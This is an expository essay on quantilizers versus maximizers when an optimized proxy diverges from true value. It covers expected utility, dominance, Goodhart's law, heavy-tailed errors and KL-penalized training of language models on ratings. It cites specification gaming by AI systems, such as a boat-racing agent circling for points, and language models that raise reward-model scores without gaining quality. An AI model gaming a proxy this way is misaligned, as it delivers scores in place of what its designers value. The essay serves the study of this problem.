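# When randomizing over the best options is dominated: proxy objective versus true value

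## The proxy, the true value and the quantilizer

A quantilizer is a proposed decision rule for artificial intelligence (AI) systems. It ranks the available options by a stated objective, such as points in a game or money earned, and picks at random from the best of them, for instance the top tenth. Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the safety of advanced AI, introduced it in 2015 and 2016 as an alternative to the more familiar rule of always taking the top option. A common objection is that the quantilizer is "dominated", meaning that an agent that took the top option would do better. The force of this objection depends largely on what "better" measures, because the people who set an objective for a machine often care about something that the objective captures only in part.

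### Expected utility and lotteries

Both rules rely on expected utility theory, an account of how to choose when the result of each option is uncertain. Utility is a number that measures how preferable an outcome is. *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (Briggs 2014) defines the expected utility of an option as the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, weighted by how likely the option is to lead to each. A plan with a 60% chance of an outcome worth 10 and a 40% chance of an outcome worth 0 has an expected utility of 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6. The theory ranks this plan equal to one that is certain to lead to an outcome worth 6.

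The same arithmetic applies when someone chooses at random. If a person tosses a fair coin to choose between a plan with expected utility 6 and one with expected utility 10, they face a lottery whose prizes are themselves lotteries. Its expected utility is 0.5 × 6 + 0.5 × 10 = 8.

Under expected utility theory, a rational agent chooses an option whose expected utility is at least as high as any other's. When several options tie for first place, any of them will do, and *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (2026) treats the choice among them as outside what the theory prescribes. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), this is the prevailing theory of instrumental rationality, or how to pursue whatever ends one has. One of its well-known difficulties is what to do when one's probabilities are imprecise.

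### The proxy and the true value

Expected utility theory takes the utility function as given. In practice somebody has to supply it, and what they can write down or measure may differ from what they care about.

British family doctors offer an everyday case. In the early 2000s the government set a target, backed by financial incentives, that patients should be able to see a general practitioner (GP) within 48 hours. By 2005, according to the Health Foundation's *GP waiting times*, 99.9% of patients could on paper get an appointment within the target time. The method of collecting the data was unreliable, however, and only 74% of patients reported being seen within 48 hours. Some practices had also held back advance appointments to hit the target, since a slot that nobody may book a fortnight ahead stays free for someone who rings today. A Healthcare Commission survey, reported by The Independent,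 found that more than 90% of patients who wanted an urgent appointment got one within 48 hours, but almost a third of patients could not book more than three days ahead.

The recorded figure overstated how quickly patients got in. Better data might have corrected this, but quick access is also only one part of good access. A patient who needs a check-up in ten days and wants to book it now gains nothing from a 48-hour target and may be worse off because of it, even if the data are perfect.

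The *proxy objective*, written U, is the stated score by which a system ranks its options. In the GP case, it is the share of patients seen within 48 hours. The *true value*, written V, is how good an option is by the standard the designers care about, which the proxy approximates. For the GPs, the government was in the designers' position, and V was something like how well patients could get the care they needed when they needed it. V is meaningful even if nobody can write it down, and if someone could write it down in usable form, there would be little reason to use a proxy.

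Papers use different letters for the proxy and the true value. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) uses U for the proxy and U* for the true value, while *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) uses V for the proxy and U for the true value.

A proxy can differ from the true value in several ways. In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Sven Neth concentrates on proxies that track some of the features that matter and leave out the rest, as a step count does for health. The 48-hour target is a proxy of this kind. Neth also mentions proxies that include all the right features but combine them too simply, for example by weighting two goods equally when one matters more. Other proxies measure something nobody values for its own sake, because people believe it goes along with something they do value. Neth does not conclude that people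 should give up proxies, because true values are often too complicated to measure and decisions have to be based on something.

A proxy can become unreliable when someone optimizes it hard. The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". This is known as Goodhart's law. In the GP case, quick appointments may have been a fair sign of a well-run practice until practices had a financial reason to produce quick appointments by any available means.

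AI systems provide more extreme examples, since a program will use strategies that a person would find absurd. Carey cites a program that learned to play the boat-racing game Coastrunners, with the game's score as its proxy. The program maximized its score by travelling in a small circle and hitting the same boost repeatedly, and it never completed the race.

### The maximizer, the base distribution and the quantilizer

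A *maximizer* is an agent that takes the option with the highest expected proxy score, as expected utility theory recommends when U is the utility function. MIRI's *New paper*, the announcement of Taylor's paper, gives the example of a maximizer tasked with making money on the stock market, with no regard for whether it causes a crash. U does not include the crash, so the crash does not affect which option the maximizer takes.

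Besides U, a quantilizer needs a *base distribution*, which is a reference probability distribution over the options. Taylor suggests weighting each action by how likely a human would be to perform it, and Carey takes the distribution from human demonstrations of a task. The designers need a source of options that they have some reason to trust on average, even if they cannot vouch for each one. Demski and Garrabrant, who find quantilization very appealing in some ways, point out that it is far from obvious where such a trusted distribution would come from.

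The quantilizer has one setting, a number q greater than 0 and at most 1. It works as follows.

1. Rank the options by expected proxy score, from best to worst.
2. Go down the ranking, adding up the probabilities that the base distribution gives to the options, and stop when the total reaches q. The options covered so far make up the *top slice*.
3. Draw one option at random from the top slice, in proportion to the base distribution.

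The quantilizer chooses an option a inside the top slice with probability γ(a)/q, where γ(a) is the option's probability under the base distribution. Dividing by q makes the probabilities sum to 1. Options below the slice have probability 0. If the last option to enter the slice would take the total past q, only enough of its base probability counts to bring the total to q. Options with equal scores can be ranked in any order.

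The "top half" is therefore half of the *probability*, which can be far from half of the options. Suppose people would choose the best-scoring plan 1% of the time, the second-best 9% of the time and the third-best 40% of the time, with the other 50% spread over many worse plans. A quantilizer with q = 0.5 chooses only among the top three plans, picking them 2%, 18% and 80% of the time. A maximizer would always pick the best-scoring plan, but this quantilizer rarely does because people rarely choose it. The quantilizer is designed this way to limit the harm that an error in U can do.

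At q = 1 the top slice contains every option, so the quantilizer imitates the base distribution and the proxy has no effect. As q shrinks towards 0, the slice narrows to the best-scoring option and the quantilizer behaves like a maximizer. Carey points out, however, that it can only choose options to which the base distribution gives some probability. A quantilizer built on human behavior will therefore never do something no human would do, whatever the value of q and however high the proxy score. At values in between, MIRI describes the quantilizer as a compromise between a human and a maximizer. Demski and Garrabrant summarize the idea as "optimize this some, but don't optimize too much".

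*Quantilization*, a topic page on the web forum LessWrong, presents the quantilizer more as a theoretical tool than as a design anyone could readily build.

### Ten plans

A small example with ten plans, a1 to a10, is enough to compare the rules. The proxy scores are 1 for a1, 2 for a2, and so on up to 10 for a10. Each score is already an expected utility, so if a plan is a lottery, its score is the average utility over its possible outcomes. The base distribution is uniform, so each plan has a probability of 10%.

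| Plans | Proxy score | Base distribution | Quantilizer, q = 0.5 | Maximizer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a1 to a5 | 1 to 5 | 10% each | 0 | 0 |
| a6 to a9 | 6 to 9 | 10% each | 20% each | 0 |
| a10 | 10 | 10% | 20% | 100% |

The maximizer takes a10. The quantilizer with q = 0.5 picks each action from a6 to a10 with probability 20%. With q = 0.25 it picks a10 and a9 with probability 40% each and a8 with probability 20%, because only half of a8's base probability falls within the top 25%. With q = 0.1 it always takes a10, just as the maximizer does.

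MIRI presents quantilization as a way to make precise the older idea of satisficing, which means settling for an option whose expected utility clears some threshold. Of the ten plans, a satisficer with a threshold of 6 would accept the same five as the quantilizer, a6 to a10. But the satisficer's rule does not determine which of them it takes, so it might always take a10, whereas the quantilizer's rule sets the probability of taking each plan.

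The example so far contains no true values. The plans could be ten ways for a GP practice to run its appointment book, scored on the 48-hour target. Plan a10 might abolish advance booking, or it might equally hire another doctor. Either would do well on the target, so the scores from 1 to 10 cannot be used to tell which it is. The scores also do not fix a scale for V. As Neth remarks, decision theory normally leaves the zero and the unit of a utility function open, so a proxy score of 10 need not correspond to ten units of what the designers care about.

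### Dominated by what measure?

The claim under examination is that the quantilizer is dominated. In the example with q = 0.5, the quantilizer picks a plan that scores below a10 four times out of five, even though a10 was available, and in the fifth case it only matches the maximizer. Randomizing in this way therefore seems wasteful.

The quantilizer gives up proxy score. In general, one choice is dominated by another if the other does at least as well on every point of comparison and better on at least one, so a claim of dominance must specify the points of comparison. They might be the possible states of the world, with U as the measure in each. They might also be the objectives that could be the true value, when the designers do not know which one is. Or the speaker may have no list in mind and mean only that the quantilizer has a lower average, in which case it matters whether the average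 is of U or of V.

U is a proxy from the designers' standpoint, because they compare it with V. An agent whose own utility function is U has nothing further to compare it with. For a practice manager who cared only about the bonus for hitting the 48-hour target, the target figure would not be a stand-in for good care, and a warning that it tracks good care badly would be irrelevant. The usual axioms of rational preference do not require an agent to adopt the designers' standpoint either. As Neth observes, an agent that obeys them maximizes *some* utility function, with no restriction on which one.

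Taylor writes from the designers' side of this divide. *Another view of quantilizers*, a January 2016 post, treats U as an estimate of an unknown true utility function, and the estimate tends to be accurate on average across the base distribution. On that reading there are two choices to assess. The system chooses a plan using U, because U is what it has. The designers choose which rule to build into the system, and V measures how the results turn out for them.

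## Why randomizing is worse on the proxy

A few lines of arithmetic show that the quantilizer never scores higher than the maximizer on the proxy and usually scores lower, so this part of the objection is correct.

### A random choice scores the average of its parts

Any random choice among options, like the coin toss between two plans, is a lottery over lotteries. *From Axioms to Algorithms* (Jingyuan Li, 2025), which puts expected utility theory into a form that a computer can check, gives an example with three prizes. One lottery has chances of 70%, 30% and 0% of yielding them, and another has chances of 20%, 30% and 50%. An agent that plays the first lottery with probability 0.6 and the second with probability 0.4 has overall chances of 50%, 30% and 20%.

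Suppose the prizes are worth 10, 5 and 0. The two lotteries then have expected utilities of 8.5 and 3.5, and the mixture has 6.5, which equals 0.6 × 8.5 + 0.4 × 3.5. Averaging the probabilities averages the expected utilities, because the probabilities enter the calculation only as weights. In mathematical terms, expected utility is linear in probabilities.

Now take an agent with options a1 to an, which picks them with probabilities p1 to pn. Its expected proxy score is

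U(p) = p1 U(a1) + … + pn U(an).

Let M be the highest score of any option, which is what the maximizer gets. The probabilities sum to 1, so M equals p1 M + … + pn M, and subtracting gives

M − U(p) = p1 (M − U(a1)) + … + pn (M − U(an)).

No term on the right can be negative, since no option scores above M, so the random choice never scores more than M. It scores exactly M only if every term is zero, which means every option it might pick scores M.

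In the ten-plan example, the quantilizer with q = 0.5 scores 0.2 × (6 + 7 + 8 + 9 + 10) = 8, and the maximizer scores 10. The gap depends on q.

| q | Plans the quantilizer may pick | Expected proxy score | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a1 to a10, 10% each | 5.5 | 4.5 |
| 0.5 | a6 to a10, 20% each | 8 | 2 |
| 0.25 | a8 (20%), a9 and a10 (40% each) | 9.2 | 0.8 |
| 0.1 | a10 | 10 | 0 |

Lowering q never lowers the quantilizer's proxy score, because it only removes the worst part of the top slice. The shortfall reaches zero at q = 0.1 because people choose a10 a tenth of the time. If they never chose it, the quantilizer could score at most 9, the score of a9, at any q, while the maximizer would still score 10. The maximizer has no limit on how far it may raise a plan's probability above the base level. If there were such a limit, the quantilizer would be the best rule on the proxy.

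The proof assumes that a top option exists. If infinitely many options score 9, 9.9, 9.99 and so on, a maximizer has no best option to choose. Even then, any random choice among them has an average score below 10, so some single option scores higher.

### The same result without the numbers

Expected utility theory rests on axioms about preferences, and one of them, independence, is enough to show why the lottery is worse. If an agent prefers p to q, independence requires it to prefer any lottery with p among the prizes to the same lottery with q in p's place.

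If we replace a6 with a10 in the quantilizer's lottery over a6 to a10, an agent that prefers a10 to a6 must prefer the new lottery. Replacing a7, a8 and a9 in the same way improves the lottery three more times, until the agent gets a10 for certain. The expected proxy score rises from 8 to 8.8, 9.4, 9.8 and finally 10, but the argument depends only on the ranking of the plans.

Jingyuan Li describes independence as central to expected utility theory and often its most controversial axiom. People's preferences appear to violate it in the Allais paradox, a problem about choices between gambles. Someone who rejects independence could in principle value a lottery above every one of its prizes, so the proof does not apply to them. It still applies to an expected utility maximizer, and the usual objection to the quantilizer uses expected utility as its standard.

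### When a coin does help

By that standard an agent never needs to randomize. Zollman (2020), in *On the normative status of mixed strategies*, points out that such an agent will mix several options only if it is indifferent between all of them. It therefore cannot regret whichever one it draws. A quantilizer can regret its draw if U is the measure. If it draws a6, it has a plan worth 6, when drawing again would be worth 8 on average and choosing a10 would be worth 10.

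Still, people flip coins, and engineers add random noise to algorithms. Icard (2019), in *Why Be Random?*, examines which assumptions fail when randomizing is useful. One such assumption is that the state of the world does not depend on how the agent chooses. In rock-paper-scissors against an opponent who learns the player's strategy before moving, the player does best to pick each move with probability one third, because the opponent can exploit any other strategy.

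Another assumption is that the agent can carry out the best plan without randomizing. Icard imagines a driver who will meet 35 stop signs at empty intersections. Each time the driver skips a sign, there is a 10% chance that a hidden patrol officer will issue a fine of 20. Stopping K times costs 1.1 to the power K, because the wear on the car compounds. The best plan is to stop 32 times and skip three signs, for an expected cost of about 27.1, but a driver with no memory of earlier signs cannot follow it. Without randomizing, that driver can only always stop, at a cost of about 28.1, or always skip, at an expected cost of 71. Skipping each sign with probability 0.1 has a lower expected cost than either, about 27.4.

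This is consistent with linearity. Flipping one coin at the start to choose between always stopping and always skipping would cost between 28.1 and 71. Flipping at every sign lets the forgetful driver follow a pattern of driving that would otherwise be impossible. The quantilizer's draw has no such benefit on the proxy, because it picks one plan from a list and the maximizer can choose any plan on that list directly.

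The proof also assumes a single probability for each state. Zollman's example is a traveler choosing between a short trip with a tight connection and a longer, safer one. The short trip is worth 1 if she makes the connection and 0 if she misses it. Suppose the long trip is worth 0.3 if she would have made the connection, because she will resent the wasted hours, and 0.8 if she would have missed it. If the chance of missing it is 20%, the short trip has an expected utility of 0.8, the long trip has 0.4, and choosing between them with a fair coin has 0.6.

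Now suppose she knows only that the chance of a delay lies between 20% and 70%. One rule is to choose the act whose lowest expected utility over that range is highest. The lowest values are 0.3 for the short trip, 0.4 for the long one and 0.475 for the coin, so by this rule she flips the coin. But if it lands on the short trip, she is left with an option that the same rule ranks below the long trip, and she wishes she had not flipped. Because of difficulties like this, Zollman concludes that a strict preference for randomizing is hard to justify. The traveler's situation also differs from the comparison on the proxy, where each plan has a single expected score, not a range.

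### A higher average and statewise dominance

A lower score on the proxy does not by itself establish dominance. *Strict Dominance and Symmetry*, a philosophy paper about wagers, distinguishes strict dominance, where one wager pays more than another in every state of the world, from weak dominance, where it never pays less and pays more in at least one state. Here, statewise dominance means weak dominance.

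Suppose first that each of the ten plans has a guaranteed outcome, so a6 yields exactly 6 points, a7 yields 7, and so on. The only uncertainty is which plan the quantilizer will draw, so we can treat each possible draw as a state. The quantilizer gets 6, 7, 8, 9 or 10 points depending on the state, while the maximizer gets 10 in every state, so the maximizer statewise dominates the quantilizer.

This argument doesn't rely on averages or the independence axiom. Someone who doubted all of expected utility theory but wanted as many points as possible would still have reason to take a10.

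A risky plan can have the highest expected score without statewise dominating the others. Suppose a10 is a gamble that pays 20 or 0 at even odds, and a9 still pays a sure 9. The expected score of a10 is still 10, so the maximizer takes it. But half the time the gamble pays 0, and an agent that took a9 ends up 9 points ahead.

Each state must now include both the draw and the result of the gamble. With a1 to a9 certain, the points are as follows.

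| Draw | Gamble succeeds (50%) | Gamble fails (50%) |
|---|---|---|
| Quantilizer draws a10 (20%) | Both get 20 | Both get 0 |
| Quantilizer draws a6 to a9 (80%) | Quantilizer 6 to 9, maximizer 20 | Quantilizer 6 to 9, maximizer 0 |

The maximizer and the quantilizer each finish ahead 40% of the time, and they tie in the remaining 20%. The maximizer still averages 10 and the quantilizer 8, and this difference comes entirely from the maximizer winning by larger margins.

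The maximizer still dominates in a sense if we count only the draws as states and use each plan's expected score as its payoff, because the comparison is again 6, 7, 8, 9 or 10 against 10. But each payoff already averages over the success and failure of the gamble, so this only restates that a10 has the highest expected score. With risky plans, the quantilizer has a lower expected proxy score, but the maximizer can still do worse in some outcomes.

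### Dominance without a higher average

Conversely, an option that dominates another always has a higher expected utility if there are finitely many states, each with positive probability. With infinitely many states this can fail, even for an agent that satisfies the best-known axioms for expected utility.

Those axioms come from the statistician Leonard Savage. In his framework, an act assigns a consequence to every state of the world. He proved that anyone whose preferences among acts satisfy seven axioms behaves like an expected utility maximizer. *A Savage-Like Axiomatization for Nonstandard Expected Utility* (2017) restates the theorem, in which the agent's probabilities cover every set of states and are *finitely additive*. This means that the probability that one of finitely many mutually exclusive events occurs is the sum of their probabilities, but this need not hold for an infinite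 sequence of such events.

Savage's axioms also imply that any event of positive probability contains an event with half its probability. A single state can't be split this way, so it must have probability 0. If the states are numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on without end, each has probability 0, although together they have probability 1.

On these states, act f always yields utility 5, and act g yields 5 + 1/n in state n, so g is better than f in every state. The first thousand states have a total probability of 0, so they contribute nothing to g's expected advantage. In every later state, g's advantage is less than 0.001, so its expected advantage is at most 0.001. The same calculation with the first million states lowers this limit to 0.000001, and using more states brings it as close to 0 as we like. The expected advantage is therefore 0, and an agent that maximizes expected utility is indifferent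 between f and g.

*Savage's Axioms Make Dominated Acts Expected Utility Maxima* (Shuo Li, 2026) presents a general version, proved jointly with Jingni Yang, for acts with payoffs in an interval of real numbers. Its dominance condition requires the agent to strictly prefer one act to another if it is at least as good in every state and strictly better throughout some event of positive probability. If the states are countably infinite, meaning they can be numbered as in the example, no preferences satisfy both this condition and Savage's axioms. For larger infinities, the proof needs the axiom of constructibility, an assumption about which sets exist that can be neither proved nor refuted from the standard axioms of set theory.

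The economist Peter Wakker had found the problem earlier. His *Savage's Axioms Usually Imply Violation of Strict Stochastic Dominance* (1993) gives an example in which an agent satisfies all of Savage's axioms and is willing to exchange an act for one that is certain to turn out worse. Wakker also shows that a dominated act can tie with the act that dominates it but can never rank above it, and that the tie cannot occur between acts with finitely many possible outcomes.

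*Savage Without Monotonicity* lists several ways to rule out such ties: countable additivity, an explicit dominance axiom, and restrictions on the acts, consequences or states. Countable additivity extends the adding-up rule to infinite sequences of events, so a sequence of events with probability 0 cannot combine into an event with positive probability. Shuo Li notes that this approach is widely used, although it leaves some sets of states without a probability.

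Shuo Li does not conclude that expected utility is wrong, and says that the tie is not a money pump, a series of trades that each look acceptable but together leave the agent worse off. The result does not help the quantilizer on the proxy, because the ten plans have finitely many outcomes, so Wakker's exception covers them and 8 is still less than 10. But it does mean that a maximizer can choose a dominated option, because a rule that accepts any option tied for first place may accept f when g is available.

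### One utility function at a time

The linearity proof doesn't depend on what U measures. It requires that each option have one fixed score and that the agent take the option with the highest score. It applies equally to a score for appointments within 48 hours, a score for good medical care, and a made-up score.

Suppose a second person scores the ten plans in exactly the reverse order, giving a1 10 points and a10 only 1. The proof still holds for these scores, so no random choice beats taking a1 every time. But the maximizer ranks plans by U, so it takes a10 and gets 1 point on the second person's scale. The quantilizer with q = 0.5 averages 0.2 × (5 + 4 + 3 + 2 + 1) = 3 points. Someone who scores plans by U will therefore disagree with the second person about which machine did better, even if both accept the proof.

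A practice manager who wants only the bonus loses an expected 2 points by drawing a plan at random from the top half, and gains nothing in return. Concluding that the government also loses from the quantilizer's draw requires a further premise about how its own ranking of the plans relates to the target figure.

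## When a higher proxy score means higher true value

The proof that no lottery beats its best prize holds for true value V as well as for the proxy score U. If a10 has the highest true value of the ten plans, the maximizer does at least as well as the quantilizer. If another plan has a higher true value, the quantilizer does better whenever its draw has a higher average true value than a10. The government cannot look up V for each plan, but it may know more general facts, such as how far the score can be off or what makes it go wrong. Some such facts are enough to justify the maximizer.

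### True value as a function of the score

The closest link between the proxy score U and the true value V is V = kU + c, with k positive. This changes only the unit and the zero point, as converting Celsius to Fahrenheit does. Because expectation is linear, the expected true value of any lottery is k times its expected score, plus c. So if one lottery or single plan has a higher expected score than another, it also has a higher expected true value. If V = 3U − 5, for example, the maximizer gets 25 and the quantilizer with q = 0.5 gets 19.

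Now suppose only that V rises whenever U rises, perhaps by uneven amounts. If each plan has a guaranteed outcome, a10 still has the highest true value and the maximizer is still best. Statewise dominance in U also implies statewise dominance in V, because it compares outcomes one state at a time, and a higher score in a state means a higher true value there.

A higher expected score can come with a lower expected true value, even when V always rises with U. Take again the risky version of a10, which gives 20 points or 0 at even odds, and let V be the square root of the points, so that each further point is worth a little less than the one before. The gamble then has an expected true value of 0.5 × 4.47 = 2.24, while a sure 9 points is worth 3. The quantilizer averages 2.63, so it beats the maximizer on true value although its expected score is 8 against the maximizer's 10. The designers could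 fix this by having the system maximize the expected square root of U, but only if they knew how V depends on U.

### A limit on every error

Call U − V the error of an option. Designers who have put U and V on a common scale may be able to say that no option's error is larger than e in either direction. The maximizer's option scores M, so its true value is at least M − e. No option that the quantilizer may draw is worth more than e above its score, so the quantilizer's expected true value is at most U(p) + e, where U(p) is its expected score. Subtracting gives

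V(maximizer) − V(quantilizer) ≥ M − U(p) − 2e.

The maximizer is therefore at least as good on the true value whenever its lead on the proxy is 2e or more. In the ten-plan example with q = 0.5, the lead is 2, so errors of up to 1 point per plan cannot make the maximizer worse on the true value. With q = 0.25, the lead is 0.8, so the same guarantee holds for errors of up to 0.4.

The bound is cautious because the quantilizer also draws a10 a fifth of the time, and an error about a10 then affects both rules equally. Counting this overlap, errors of up to 1.25 cannot reverse the order in the example. Errors of 1.5 can reverse it if U overrates a10 by 1.5 and underrates a6 to a9 by 1.5 each, since the maximizer then gets a true value of 8.5 and the quantilizer averages 8.9.

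If every plan's proxy score is within e of its true value, the maximizer's plan is worth at most 2e less than the plan with the highest true value. The best plan scores at most e below its true value. The maximizer's plan scores at least as high as the best plan, and its true value is at most e below its own score.

For a system that plans many steps ahead, a small e is hard to achieve because errors accumulate. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) studies agents that plan with an inaccurate model of how their actions change the world. Suppose an agent can earn between 0 and 1 at each step, and its model misjudges the probability of any event in the next step by at most one percentage point. With an effective planning horizon of 10 steps, the paper's formula gives a limit of 0.83 on the error in the predicted total, out of a possible 10. With a horizon of 100 steps, the limit is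 almost 50 out of a possible 100. The paper also constructs a case where the error equals the limit, so no tighter general limit is possible. It then adds two such errors, as the 2e argument does, to find how far ahead an agent can plan before its model's comparison of two plans can be wrong by more than a chosen amount.

### Errors that are small only on average

Designers can test a proxy by sampling plans from the base distribution and comparing their scores with their true values. This can show that the errors are small on average, but it usually doesn't establish a limit on every error. Taylor makes much the same assumption about average error in treating U as an estimate.

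If the average size of the error is d, a plan with base probability p contributes p times its own error to that average, so its error can be as large as d/p. In the ten-plan example, an average error of 0.5 allows an error of 5 in a single plan. Suppose U overrates a10 by 5 and scores every other plan correctly. The maximizer then gets 5, and the quantilizer with q = 0.5 gets 0.2 × (6 + 7 + 8 + 9 + 5) = 7. If people would choose a plan only once in 10,000 times, the same average allows an error of 5,000, and ordinary sampling would probably never find the plan. The maximizer looks for high scores however rarely people would choose those plans, so it is likely to take one that U greatly overrates. A quantilizer never draws a plan more than 1/q times as often as people would, which limits its expected loss even in the worst case.

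A strong correlation between score and true value gives no better protection. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example of a text generator with three possible outputs.

| Output | Probability in the base distribution | Proxy score | True acceptability |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 49% | 0.62 | 0.9 |
| Second | 49% | 0.48 | 0.6 |
| Third | 2% | 0.64 | 0.4 |

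Across the base distribution, the correlation between score and acceptability is about 0.88. But the third output scores slightly higher than the first, because the proxy partly rewards a feature unrelated to quality. A maximizer always produces the third output and gets 0.4, less than the generator's average of 0.74 without optimization. A quantilizer with q = 0.5 produces the first output 96% of the time and averages 0.88, but with q = 0.02 it behaves the same as the maximizer.

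A stricter test of the proxy does not remove the problem in principle. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) proves that for any true value function and any way of sampling the states on which designers check the proxy, some catastrophic proxy passes the check, however strict it is. Optimizing for a catastrophic proxy eventually drives the expected true value to its lowest possible level. The proof constructs one by adding a thin spike to the true value function at the worst state, which gives that state the highest score. If the spike is thin enough, it hardly affects the check. The theorem shows that such a proxy exists, but not that careful designers would write one.

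*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) shows that a sufficiently capable agent that maximizes a proxy does worse than one that ignores it, unless the proxy contains an astronomical number of bits about the true reward. The paper also proves Goldilocks' law, which states that, however few bits the designers can communicate, some proxy lets an agent with sufficiently limited capabilities improve on current performance.

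### Random errors with light tails

In these examples, the bad plan scores high because someone built the example that way. Errors may also be random, with no tendency to favor bad plans over good ones.

Suppose U = V + X, where X is the error, and V and X are independent and follow normal distributions (bell curves), with X averaging zero. The expected true value of an option with a given score then lies between that score and the average true value of all options. The larger V's share of the variance in scores, the closer the expected true value is to the score. If the average is 5.5 and V's share is a half, a plan that scores 10 has an expected true value of 5.5 + 0.5 × (10 − 5.5) = 7.75. The quantilizer's draw, which scores 8 on average, has an expected true value of 6.75.

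High scores are therefore partly luck, and a10's true value will probably be below 10. But the maximizer is still best. The expected true value of an option with score U is kU + c, with k > 0, so a policy with a higher expected score also has a higher expected true value. Here the maximizer leads by 2 in expected score and by 1 in expected true value.

A higher proxy score can mean higher true value even when the error is correlated with the true value. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) covers this case, with variance a for the true value V, variance b for the error X, and covariance c. If the true value varies more than the error, the expected true value among options that score above a high threshold m is roughly m × (a + c)/(a + b + 2c), which grows without limit as m rises. The correlation between score and true value among those options shrinks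 to zero. The paper's term for this is "benign Goodhart", because the expected true value keeps rising anyway.

The condition on the variances can fail even when neither distribution looks unusual on its own. Suppose the true value has variance 1, the error has variance 4, and their covariance is −1.5, so that U tends to overrate bad options. The multiplier is then (1 − 1.5)/(1 + 4 − 3) = −0.25, so expected true value falls as the score rises, at every score.

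### Heavy-tailed errors

Extreme errors are very rare under a normal distribution. A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if the probability of exceeding a threshold shrinks more slowly than any decaying exponential as the threshold rises. Wealth and financial returns are standard examples.

How strongly a high score favors the better plan depends on the tails of the error distribution. To score 11, a plan with a true value of 1 needs an error of 10, while a plan with a true value of 0 needs an error of 11. The table shows how many times likelier the better plan is to reach a given score, for three kinds of error.

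| Error | Score of 11 | Score of 101 |
|---|---|---|
| Normal, standard deviation 1 | About 36,000 times | About 4 × 10⁴³ times |
| Exponential, mean 1 | 2.7 times | 2.7 times |
| Power law, density falling as x to the power −3.5 | 1.4 times | 1.04 times |

With normally distributed errors, the higher a plan's score, the stronger the evidence that it is the better plan. With exponential errors, the evidence stops getting stronger. With power-law errors, which are heavy-tailed, the evidence gets weaker as the score rises. An enormous score is then almost no evidence, because an enormous error would explain it nearly as well whether the plan is better or worse.

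*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) analyzes the case where true values are spread evenly between 0 and 1. It considers the top-scoring fraction of options, the same set a quantilizer samples from, and lets that fraction shrink. With exponential errors, the expected true value rises and then levels off. With power-law errors, it rises and then falls sharply back to the average of the base distribution. Given enough options, the maximizer also ends up at that average. A quantilizer with a moderate q can achieve an expected true value near the peak, but one with a very small q does no better than the maximizer.

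The power-law case gives a rough rule for how selective it is safe to be. If the correlation between score and true value over all options is 0.9, taking less than about the top 49% can already be counterproductive. A correlation of 0.99 allows about the top 14%, and choosing the top 1% safely requires a correlation of 0.99995. The rule does not hold for every distribution. When true values also follow a power law, the outcome depends on whether true value or error has the heavier tail. The score becomes an almost perfect guide at the top if true value does. If error does, the proxy eventually becomes misleading, but in one example this happens only at about the top four-millionth of options.

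Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove a similar contrast when true values have no upper limit. They too consider options that score above a threshold, and they assume that error and true value are independent. If the error is heavy-tailed and the tail of the true value is sufficiently lighter, the expected true value returns to the base average as the threshold rises, even though the scores become enormous. They call this catastrophic Goodhart. If the error's tail falls off fast enough, as a normal distribution's does, the expected true value grows without limit.

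Kwa and colleagues mainly study a safeguard that developers use when they train language models on human ratings. A learned model of the ratings supplies the proxy score, and a penalty discourages the trained model from straying far from a base model. The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average logarithm of the ratio of an output's new probability to its old one. They prove that when scores are heavy-tailed, a policy can reach any average score with an arbitrarily small KL divergence.

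A model can raise its average proxy score while staying close to the base model by making extreme scores slightly less rare. Suppose the base model exceeds a score t with probability t^−2.5. Raising the chance of scoring above 1,000 to one in a thousand adds about 1.7 to the average score, with a KL divergence of about 0.009. Raising the chance of scoring above a million to one in a million adds the same amount, with a divergence of about 0.00002. If those scores are mostly error, the model's outputs are no better than before.

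Other limits are harder to get around. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) replaces the KL penalty with Rényi divergences, a family of measures that give more weight to large increases in probability. It proves that capping such a divergence keeps the expected score bounded for a broad class of heavy-tailed distributions. The strictest divergence in the family depends only on the largest increase, and a quantilizer caps it because it multiplies no option's probability by more than 1/q. This cap limits how far errors can inflate the score, but does not by itself make the chosen options good.

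The favorable results for light tails depend on the error being independent of true value, and Kwa and colleagues give an example where they fail without it. Let true values be normally distributed around 0 with a standard deviation of 1. The proxy U equals the true value for every option worth less than −1 or more than 1. For the middling options, the error is normal with a standard deviation of 2. The errors have light tails and average zero at every level of true value. But a very high score is much more likely to come from a middling option with a large error than from an option that really is that good. As the score rises, the expected true value therefore tends to 1, the most a middling option can be worth, instead of growing without limit. Kwa and colleagues give the limit as 0, but it should be 1 because the best of the middling options are the most likely to reach a very high score.

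With other kinds of dependence, the expected true value of the top slice can even fall below the base average. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct errors that have the same mean and variance for every option but a thicker tail for worse ones. As the top slice narrows, its expected true value falls without limit. Majka and El-Mhamdi describe another case, in which the true value falls towards its minimum, and falls faster when the error has a lighter tail. So if errors depend on the quality of the option, light tails don't ensure that a higher proxy score means higher true value.

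Kwa and colleagues also examined the tails of two real models of human ratings. They used both models to score 30,000 random strings of text fragments, and the larger model to score another 16,000 strings written by a language model. The scores were mostly consistent with light tails. If errors are light-tailed and independent of true value, more optimization should increase true value, but earlier experiments had found that true quality fell as optimization continued. Kwa and colleagues think this happened because the errors were not independent of true value, though they note that better search methods might still uncover heavy tails.

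### Proxies that never conflict with the true value

Designers who know little about the proxy's errors might want the stronger guarantee that raising the proxy never lowers the true value. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) prove in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* that this guarantee is almost never available.

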